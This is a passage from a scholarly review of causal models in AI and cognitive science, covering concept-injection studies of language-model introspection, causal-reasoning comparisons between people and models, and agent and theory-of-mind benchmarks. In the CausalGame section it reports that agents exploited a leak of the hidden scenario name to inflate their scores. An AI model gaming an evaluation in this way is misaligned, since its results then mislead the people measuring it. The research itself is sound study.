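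Some evidence suggests that finding the algorithm helps with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task. For example, the task with price bounds can be altered by giving the prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used, and the researchers could tell from the internal variables whether it had. This helped in cases where other methods of prediction could fail.

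Prediction also matters for deciding when a network has made a mistake. Suppose the adding network stores 16 instead of 17 for 8 + 9 and gets every other sum right. The algorithm that fits it perfectly is "a + b, except that 8 + 9 is 16". By the strict definition, the network carries out this algorithm without error. To say the network is wrong about 8 + 9, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, "a + b", even though it fits slightly less well.

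Geiger, Harding and Icard note that on many philosophical accounts, a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it, so the choice between the two algorithms affects whether the units represent a + b at all. They suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. It may predict more of the network's behaviour on new inputs, and the larger system may tend to correct the stored 16 as an error. Further training could provide evidence of such a tendency if it removed the exception but left the rest of the addition unchanged.

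## Are a model's reports about itself caused by the states they describe?

A language model may say that it was unsure of an answer, and be right, without its uncertainty having caused the report. Suppose a model is unsure of half of its answers. If someone asks about this afterwards, the model says it was unsure in 90% of the cases where it was and in 10% of the cases where it wasn't. Any of three invented causal graphs could produce these figures:

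- *State → report.* The model reports its state directly and makes a mistake 10% of the time.
- *State → earlier text → report.* The model hedges in 90% of the answers it is unsure of and 10% of the others. It later rereads its answer and says it was unsure if it finds a hedge.
- *State ← question → report.* Half of the questions are about recent events. The model is unsure about 90% of these and 10% of the others. It has also learned from its training data to say that it is unsure about recent events, and does so whatever its state.

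To separate the graphs, a researcher has to make the model sure or unsure from outside while keeping the earlier text the same. The quantity to measure is

P(says unsure | do(unsure, text)) − P(says unsure | do(sure, text)).

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model says it was unsure when it was and when it wasn't:

| Source of the report | No intervention | State changed | State changed, text held fixed |
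|---|---|---|---|
| State | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Earlier text | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Question | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher can easily hold the text fixed with a language model, either by asking before the model has written anything or by writing the earlier text for it. It is much harder to change one internal state and nothing else.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, mentions a real case that resembles the last graph. In one model, the mechanism that recognises whether a person or thing is familiar seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. The model could therefore correctly say that it knows about someone without retrieving any facts about them.

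### What counts as introspection

In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan proposed that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. By this definition, a model that infers its uncertainty from its own hedges is introspecting. Lindsey describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who point out that anyone could read the same hedges. They would count a self-report as introspective only if the model's method is more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

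Lindsey agrees that reading one's own transcript shouldn't count, and sets four conditions:

1. *Accuracy.* The report is true.
2. *Grounding.* If the state had been different, the report would have changed to match.
3. *Internality.* The state's influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state, and the report comes from this recognition.

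The last condition deals with a case that the three graphs don't separate. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the next word. The report is accurate, and the state caused it without help from earlier text, but the model didn't recognise the state. One way to exclude this case is to ask whether the model notices an unusual thought, since a tendency to say "love" doesn't supply the answer to that question.

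### Predicting oneself

Earlier research tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. As Lindsey recounts, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), they reported that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it, and took this as a sign of privileged access.

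A model's weights determine both its behaviour and its prediction of that behaviour, so the two can agree without the model observing any current state. Similarly, someone might predict which film their twin will choose because they have the same taste, without knowing what the twin is thinking. Song and colleagues found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no greater than this effect would explain. Lindsey prefers to call this ability to predict oneself self-modelling.

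Plunkett and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, and the models could then report those weights without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models can't have learned them from human writing. However, the training could have affected the choices and the reports along separate paths. Hao and Ho also used training to change how models described themselves, but they didn't show how the descriptions affected the models' choices.

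### Injecting a thought

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) first presented experiments in which Lindsey intervened directly on a model's activations. He chose 50 words at random and recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by each word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get one vector per concept.

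Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. He added a concept vector, usually multiplied by 2, to one layer's activations from just before this question until the end of the reply. The prompt was the same whichever concept he injected.

A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. When the concept was injected at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials would produce no false alarms only about 5% of the time.

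Further comparisons tested simpler explanations of the result:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes the model say "yes" to anything | Unrelated questions that it normally answers "no" | No increase in "yes" |
| The model claims a detection so that it can talk about the concept | It may choose a concept to talk about if it detects nothing | 18% detection in 50 trials |
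| The model notices any disturbance equally well | Random vectors | 9 detections in 100 trials, and only with larger vectors |

These results are good evidence that the injected state sometimes causes the report internally, though most trials failed. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it began to deny an injection, wrote "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. The text it had already written caused that change, and Lindsey didn't count such cases as successes.

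Success also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in only two of 50 replies. He did not check the details that models added, such as a claim that the thought felt intense. He also reports no direct evidence of the recognition that his fourth condition requires.

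### Noticing without identifying

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the detection result in large open-weight models. The models often detected that something was abnormal but did not reliably identify it. Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came sooner than right ones.

Such a model detects that something is present without identifying what it is. "I detect a thought" may then be a grounded report even though "about an apple" is a guess, so a researcher has to test each part of a report separately. Lindsey's results are compatible with this, since Opus 4.1 sometimes detected random vectors but described them with apparently arbitrary words. A simple anomaly detector could explain this detection, but it would have to account for context, because activations that are normal for one prompt may be abnormal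 for another.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when models used the assistant persona they acquire in later training. Lindsey had found that models without this later training often gave false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

A report learned in training can still depend on the state it describes. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), researchers taught a model with 7 billion parameters to report concepts briefly injected into its activations. When they injected "volcano", a concept they hadn't used in training, the model identified it correctly. Training had given the model a rule for reporting, but its answer still depended on its activations. Training shapes almost everything a language model says, so the useful question is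 whether the rule it has learned takes the state as an input.

### "Did I mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments used a state that models have some reason to monitor. A model was asked which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but Lindsey wrote the model's reply himself, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually answered that it was an accident.

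The model could have denied meaning to say "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by consulting what it had been about to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the forced reply. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the reply. Since the text hadn't changed, the model must have used its earlier activations.

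The claim to have meant "bread" was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A report can therefore be grounded in an internal state and still be wrong about what happened. The most effective layer was slightly over halfway through the network and differed from the one in the detection experiment, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied a much simpler version of this check in agents that had never seen human text. The agents were two small neural networks. Each had a private number (0, 1 or 2) and needed its partner's number to act correctly. At each step, an agent could send one of six signals or stay silent. The signals had no meaning at first, but the agents learned to use them to convey their numbers.

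Each agent also received an echo of its last signal, but in 25% of cases a random signal replaced the real one. Sending signals carried a penalty, so agents often stayed silent. An altered echo made the sender more likely to signal again:

| Condition | Increase in signalling after an altered echo |
|---|---|
| Sender | 11.8 points |
| Partner | 0.1 points |
| Sender, with the partner's messages cut off | 11.7 points |
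| Sender, with the echo cut off | 0.0 points |
| Sender trained without an echo | −0.2 points |

Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well as those trained with one, so the task didn't require monitoring the echo. The sender's response was positive in all ten training runs, but it varied from run to run, and only three runs led to regular resending that helped correct errors.

Wu and Xiao argue that an agent compares the echo with the signal it meant to send. Part of their evidence is that a probe could read the intended signal from the agent's hidden state with 100% accuracy, but the transmitted signal with only 75%. This is weak evidence for a comparison, because the hidden state produces the intended signal and any random replacement happens afterwards. The same gap should appear in an agent that never checks anything. Agents trained without an echo also encoded their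 intended signals.

The result was better at the step after the signal, when a probe could tell with 93% accuracy whether the echo had been altered, compared with 75% for always answering "no". The agent evidently compares the echo with something. It may remember its signal, or it may work out again what it would have sent, since it could still see its private number. Changing the number between the signal and the echo would distinguish these possibilities. An agent that remembered its signal would accept a correct echo, whereas one that worked it out again would treat it as altered.

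This fails Lindsey's third condition for introspection, because the agent learns of the error from its own output. But researchers can trace this self-monitoring from input to response, and the agents could not have learned what to do from human descriptions of the self.

### Which states can a model report?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the activations h in layer ℓ at position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′, and averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 texts:

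J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Combining J_ℓ with the network's usual way of choosing words gives one direction for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say that word now or later. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can combine to form.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active just before the model answered. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby" at the same strength, the model answered "rugby". They also repeated the injected-thought experiment, adding the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model named lightning as the thought but didn't mention it earlier in its reply.

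These effects are partly built into the method, since the researchers chose the directions for their influence on words. So the researchers also made concept vectors by Lindsey's method, which doesn't use the J-space, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In the experiment on naming an item, swapping this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same strength. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant J-space activity at its normal level. Reports therefore seem to depend on a small part of what the network represents about a concept.

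The model can use the same information in other tasks without this part. The researchers took eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated and replaced the model's direction for that language with its direction for another. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

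After the swap, the model's report depends on one representation of the language and its writing depends on another. A researcher who changed only the first representation would find the report perfectly grounded, even though it would give a user the wrong answer about what was guiding the writing.

Asking can also bring information into the J-space. When the model continued text with lines of a certain length, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same change did not affect where the model broke its lines. A successful report therefore doesn't show that the reported representation was active before anyone asked.

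Gurnee and colleagues also found possible reactions that models don't express. When they forced the model to choose an option it had earlier rejected, such as the wrong side of a trade-off between animal welfare and food prices, the word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, yet the model went on to defend the choice in 88% of cases. Their method misses concepts that have no single-word name and can't show how concepts combine, so a model may have reactions that don't appear in the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed partly in response to their questions.

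### When an intervention changes reports of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness. They removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position in some of the middle layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but their accounts were detached and mechanical, and mentioned feelings and sensations much less. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect.

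This shows that activity in the J-space helps cause language about experience, but not that the activity is an experience or that a model loses an experience when the activity is removed. When the researchers asked for a description of a person waiting for dreaded news, the same removal made the model's description read something like a log of events. The J-space therefore supports descriptions of anyone's experience, including imaginary people's, and makes words such as "feeling" more likely.

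Other interventions change how willing a model is to make a claim. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, cite *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) for the finding that training a model to be honest makes it claim consciousness more often. Honesty training may weaken a learned habit of denying consciousness, and without that habit the model might talk about itself as the people in its training data do. Its claims could then be sincere but mistaken, so the finding doesn't establish that the model had been hiding its experiences.

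Steering a model towards honesty or away from deception would still leave it uncertain whether the model's reports are caused by the states they describe. Either method changes the rule that turns states into reports, and that rule can change while the states it might report stay the same. To find out whether a claim of experience is grounded, a researcher would have to keep the rule fixed and change the state, which requires knowing which state to change.

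Normandale and colleagues suggest starting with attention, which is easier to measure. If a model contains a variable that represents its own attention, changing that variable should predictably affect both what the model prioritises and what it reports. They call this a test for consciousness, although they don't claim that modelling one's own attention is sufficient for experience. It is more convincing as a test of self-reports, because it requires the state to perform its supposed function as well as affect the report. The swap from Spanish to French changed the report without changing the writing, so it would fail this kind of test. To test reports of experience this way, researchers would first have to agree on what an experience does in a language model besides causing reports.

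## What do causal models contribute to comparing human and machine cognition?

Words such as "belief" and "unsure" developed to describe people, so claiming that they fit a machine involves comparing it with people. Psychologists use causal models as theories of how people reason, and neuroscientists use them to decide what they can conclude from brain data. Both also use them to infer what people want and believe from what they do. Each use supports a different comparison with machines.

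### Causal models as theories of reasoning

A causal Bayes net is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a structural causal model (SCM), it doesn't need explicit noise terms. Many psychologists think people's everyday causal knowledge works roughly like a causal Bayes net. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) reviews work by Alison Gopnik on how children test causal hypotheses in play, and by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum on how people quickly build a causal model of an unfamiliar situation. Steven Sloman and others have used the three steps of abduction, action and prediction to model how people think about what might have been.

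Even rats seem to distinguish seeing from doing. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. Later they had a lever that made the noise. They searched for food when they heard the noise by itself, but searched less when they made it by pressing the lever. A causal Bayes net predicts this, because a noise the rat made itself is not evidence of the light.

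Psychologists often test causal reasoning with two causes of one effect. Suppose a lawn is wet if it rained, if a sprinkler ran, or both, and is dry otherwise. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, and each has a probability of 1/2. Three of the four equally likely combinations make the lawn wet, and it rained in two of those three, so learning that the lawn is wet raises the probability of rain to 2/3. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, two combinations remain, with rain in one of them, and the probability falls back to 1/2. Psychologists call this drop explaining away. Someone who merely associated rain and sprinklers with wet lawns might instead think rain more likely after learning that the sprinkler ran.

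In 2017, Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published an experiment in which 48 students answered 11 questions of this kind. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high socio-economic mobility. The students rated from 0 to 100 how likely one variable was, given the values of others. They explained away only weakly. They also thought that one cause made the other more likely when they knew nothing about the effect, although the two causes were supposed to be independent.

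In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to four language models. The stories included no probabilities, so the questions had no uniquely correct numerical answers. The researchers therefore also fitted a causal Bayes net to each set of answers.

| | Correlation with people's answers | Explaining away | Correlation with the fitted Bayes net |
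|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Weak | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Stronger than people | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Strongest | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | None | 0.73 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | None | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro also violated the independence of the causes more than people did. Part of the difference between people and models may come from the procedure. People moved a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle, while the models output a number.

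Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. They measured explaining away as how much less probable one cause is, given the effect, when the other cause is present rather than absent. For the lawn, this difference is 100 − 50 = 50 points. In the study, it was about 10 points for people and typically much larger for the models. Most models also treated the causes as independent. Replacing the variables' names with random strings, or adding irrelevant sentences, changed many models' answers. Reasoning step by step often made the answers more stable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed.

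### Is weak explaining away a mistake?

A person may suspect causes that the story doesn't mention. Suppose somebody thinks the lawn is wet 40% of the time even without rain or a sprinkler, perhaps because of dew. They also think that rain and the sprinkler each have a 50% chance of wetting a lawn that would otherwise be dry. The probability that the lawn is wet is then 0.4 with neither rain nor the sprinkler, 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 with one of them, and 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 with both.

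| Probability of rain, given a wet lawn | No other causes | Other causes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler off | 100% | 64% |
| Sprinkler unknown | 67% | 58% |
| Sprinkler on | 50% | 55% |
| Explaining away | 50 points | 9 points |

A perfectly consistent reasoner can therefore explain away about as weakly as people do. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) fitted Bayes nets of this form to language models. The models that explained away strongly and respected independence behaved as if the effect occurred at most 10% of the time without the stated causes. Models that did worse on either test behaved as if it occurred between 15% and 62% of the time without them.

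Dettki, Wu and Rehder describe most models as following the stated rule more strictly than people do. That helps in a textbook exercise but could lead to a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, where a patient may have a disease nobody has mentioned. The instructions didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and models may have been answering slightly different questions.

The violations of independence are harder to justify. Even if a wet lawn could have other causes, that doesn't make rain evidence that the sprinkler ran. The inference would be reasonable only if people suspected a link between rain and the sprinkler, such as a gardener who runs the sprinkler in rainy weeks.

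### Similar answers from different processes

A model can match people's answers without reasoning as they do. For example, it may have learned from textbooks how to solve problems about two causes. Random names for the variables stop a model from relying on what it has learned about economics or the weather, but it could still recognise the type of problem.

Dettki and colleagues also tried the mutation sampler, a theory of how people make these judgments. According to this theory, people imagine a situation in which all the variables are present or all are absent, change one variable at a time, and estimate probabilities from the situations they pass through. After only a few changes, the causes still tend to occur together, which would account for both weak explaining away and violations of independence. Adding this process improved the fit for people and for three of the four models,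 although only slightly for Claude. But the better fit doesn't show that a language model imagines situations one after another, because any process that made the causes seem associated would produce similar answers.

Researchers who study animals also have to work out whether success at a task reflects understanding. In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a trap. A few capuchin monkeys learned to succeed after many attempts, but the pattern of their errors suggested that they didn't understand the trap. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end of the tube almost immediately when the arrangement changed. Adapting to a change like this is better evidence of understanding than the success rate on one arrangement, though Torresan and Baltieri note that some researchers dispute it.

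*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can discover causes for themselves. The agent designs a drone by choosing how well to protect each of seven components. It may send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and can inspect damage only on those that survive. It then submits a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones.

In one scenario, a working antenna makes a drone easier for enemies to detect. To use invented numbers, suppose bad weather breaks half of the antennas, and 90% of drones with broken antennas survive, compared with 50% of drones with working antennas. Then 0.45/0.70, or 64%, of the surviving drones have broken antennas. An agent might conclude that antennas need more protection, but protecting them would lower the survival rate.

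Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, achieved an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 49% for submitting the initial design unchanged and between 78% and 85% for the best possible designs. When the researchers removed the bias towards surviving drones, the average across models rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. Giving GPT-5.5 more computation for reasoning made no consistent difference.

Only 5–7% of runs earned credit for the causal reasoning in their written explanations. Other language models graded the explanations and agreed only moderately on these scores, and an agent may not write down everything it worked out. But the agents' designs show similar failures. In about 10% of runs on the antenna scenarios, the agent found a good setting and then submitted a worse one.

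Some agents also succeeded without discovering anything from the data. In early runs, the software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, and agents that used it raised their survival rates by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers closed this leak before collecting their main results. They compared the agents with a calculated optimum and simple strategies, so the results don't show whether people would do better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest in the study.

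### What brain data can establish

To study the process directly, researchers have to look inside the brain or the network. Neuroscientists use encoding models, which predict brain activity from a stimulus such as a picture, and decoding models, which predict the stimulus or a person's response from brain activity. A probe on a neural network is a decoding model. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) sets out which causal conclusions each type of model supports, depending on whether researchers study the effects of a stimulus or the activity that comes before a response.

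A hypothetical experiment shows why the type of model matters. A researcher shows people faces (S = 1) and houses (S = 0) in random order and records activity in three brain regions. The first region's activity, N, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the picture. The second region's activity is V = S + N, and the third region's activity, W, copies V with some random errors.

V and W are higher on average for faces, and N is not, so an encoding model correctly finds that the picture affects V and W. A decoding model that uses only V is right 75% of the time, because V = 1 could mean a face with low N or a house with high N. Adding N makes it always right, because S = V − N, and W then adds no information. The best decoding model therefore uses N and ignores W, even though the picture affects W and not N.

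The same reasoning applies to other findings:

| Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A region's activity differs between randomly chosen pictures | The picture affects the region |
| A region helps to decode the picture | The picture may or may not affect the region |
| Activity differs between pictures, but the region adds nothing to decoding from the others | The picture affects the region only through other recorded regions |
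| A region's activity correlates with a later response | The region affects the response, or something else affects both |
| A region's activity is unrelated to a later response | The region doesn't affect the response |

The third and fifth conclusions assume that no two effects cancel exactly, and that the researcher has enough data and a flexible enough model to detect any relation.

Interventions can settle the fourth case. Damage to a region (a lesion) shows whether behaviour depends on it, and electrical or magnetic stimulation shows whether changing its activity changes behaviour. Neither is as precise as do(V = 1), because a stroke may also damage nearby regions or the fibres between them, other regions may compensate during recovery, and the effects of stimulation can spread.

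Researchers can't rerun a brain exactly as they can an artificial network, because the brain changes between trials. Brain scanners also combine signals from large numbers of neurons. Neuroscientists can use the better access to networks to check their own methods. They can draw conclusions from a network's activations as if it were a brain, then test those conclusions by intervening on the network.

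Comparisons between networks and brains can be confounded even when researchers have good access to the network. If a network and a person are shown the same pictures of faces and houses, activity in one will predict activity in the other, because both depend on the pictures. Matching interventions on the network and the brain would be more informative. For example, if damage to a brain region made people mistake certain faces for houses, researchers could remove the units in the network that seem to correspond to that region and see whether it made the same mistakes.

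### Inferring minds from actions

People usually judge each other's thoughts without any access to the brain. Inverse planning is a formal account of how they might do it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe it as starting from a model of how a rational agent's beliefs and goals lead to actions, and running that model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(mental states | actions) ∝ P(actions | mental states) × P(mental states).

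Suppose there is a 70% chance that Maya prefers the café to the bakery and, independently, a 10% chance that she thinks the café is closed. She goes to the place she prefers unless she thinks it is closed. One morning she goes to the bakery. She would do this if she preferred the bakery (30%), or if she preferred the café but thought it was closed (0.7 × 0.1 = 7%), for a total probability of 37%. Her choice therefore lowers the probability that she prefers the café from 70% to 7/37, or 19%, and raises the probability that she thinks the café is closed from 10% to 10/37, or 27%.

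Belief and desire are two causes of one action, so one can explain away the other. If we learn that Maya prefers the bakery, the probability that she thinks the café is closed returns to 10%, whereas if we learn that she prefers the café, that probability rises to 100%.

Researchers used to write such models by hand for each task. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to propose the possible mental states and estimate the probabilities. Their program adds another mental variable if doing so makes the answer sufficiently more certain. But adding the wrong variable could lead the program to assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

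Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, instead trained a neural network to infer preferences and beliefs from simulated walks. They chose the SCM themselves:

preferences → type of activity → destination ← beliefs

destination → path

There are 24 places, four for each of six types of activity, such as getting food. An agent chooses an activity according to its preferences, then chooses a place for that activity that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest path. All the places are open, but agents often believe a few are closed. The network receives the agent's earlier walks and its current path so far. It estimates the agent's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path.

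Given the first half of an agent's path, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. An inverse-planning program that had a model of how the agents move scored 34.8%. Given the whole path, the network scored 55.6% and the program scored 93.1%. The network did about as well on agents that weren't in its training data. When agents had new patterns of false beliefs, it scored 51.9% on whole paths, compared with 43.6% for a network that was trained with the same labels but didn't have to predict through explicit beliefs and preferences.

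The researchers also edited the estimated mental states. Replacing an agent's preferences with a preference for one type of activity raised the predicted probability of going somewhere for that activity by an average of 34 percentage points. Marking the true destination as closed in the agent's beliefs lowered the predicted probability of going there by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for new agents. In the simulator, agents never go to a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The network has therefore learned the role of preferences much better than the role of beliefs. Removing its estimates of beliefs changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

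Training also required the true preferences and beliefs of every simulated agent, which can't be observed directly in real people. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as whether people change their routes only after hearing that a station has closed. Because the simulator also guarantees that the SCM is correct, the experiment can show whether a network recovers beliefs and preferences when they exist as separate causes, but not whether they are separate causes in people or AI systems.

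### Do minds divide into the same variables?

Lange and Kording doubt that one fixed SCM can capture human causal thinking. In their example, dominoes stand in a ring, and each can knock over either neighbour. The direction of every arrow depends on which domino somebody pushes and which way. People also change their variables to suit their purpose. Someone planning a journey may think of a bicycle as a means of transport, and think about its chain and gears only when it breaks.

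The variables in a model of the mind may be just as unstable. Doering and colleagues' SCM treats preferences and beliefs as independent, but people sometimes believe what they want to be true and give up wanting what they think they can't have. A modeller can represent both influences by giving beliefs and preferences separate values at each moment. A person who divides up the situation differently from one moment to the next is harder to represent.

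Torresan and Baltieri object that Bayesian accounts usually describe an agent with variables that the scientist has chosen, and leave out how the agent acquires a causal view of its own. The choice of variables matters more for machines, because scientists draw variables such as "belief" from their experience of people. A person's belief about the language of a text normally guides both what they say about the text and how they continue it. But when researchers changed the representation behind Claude's report that a passage was in Spanish, Claude called the passage French and kept writing in Spanish. A model of Claude with one variable for this belief would wrongly predict that it would continue in French.

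Human beliefs can also guide some behaviors and not others. After damage to the visual cortex, some people can point to objects that they say they cannot see. A single variable for what a person sees works well for most people but fails for these patients. Researchers can test how well such a variable works for a given machine by intervening and measuring how often one change affects everything that the variable is supposed to guide.
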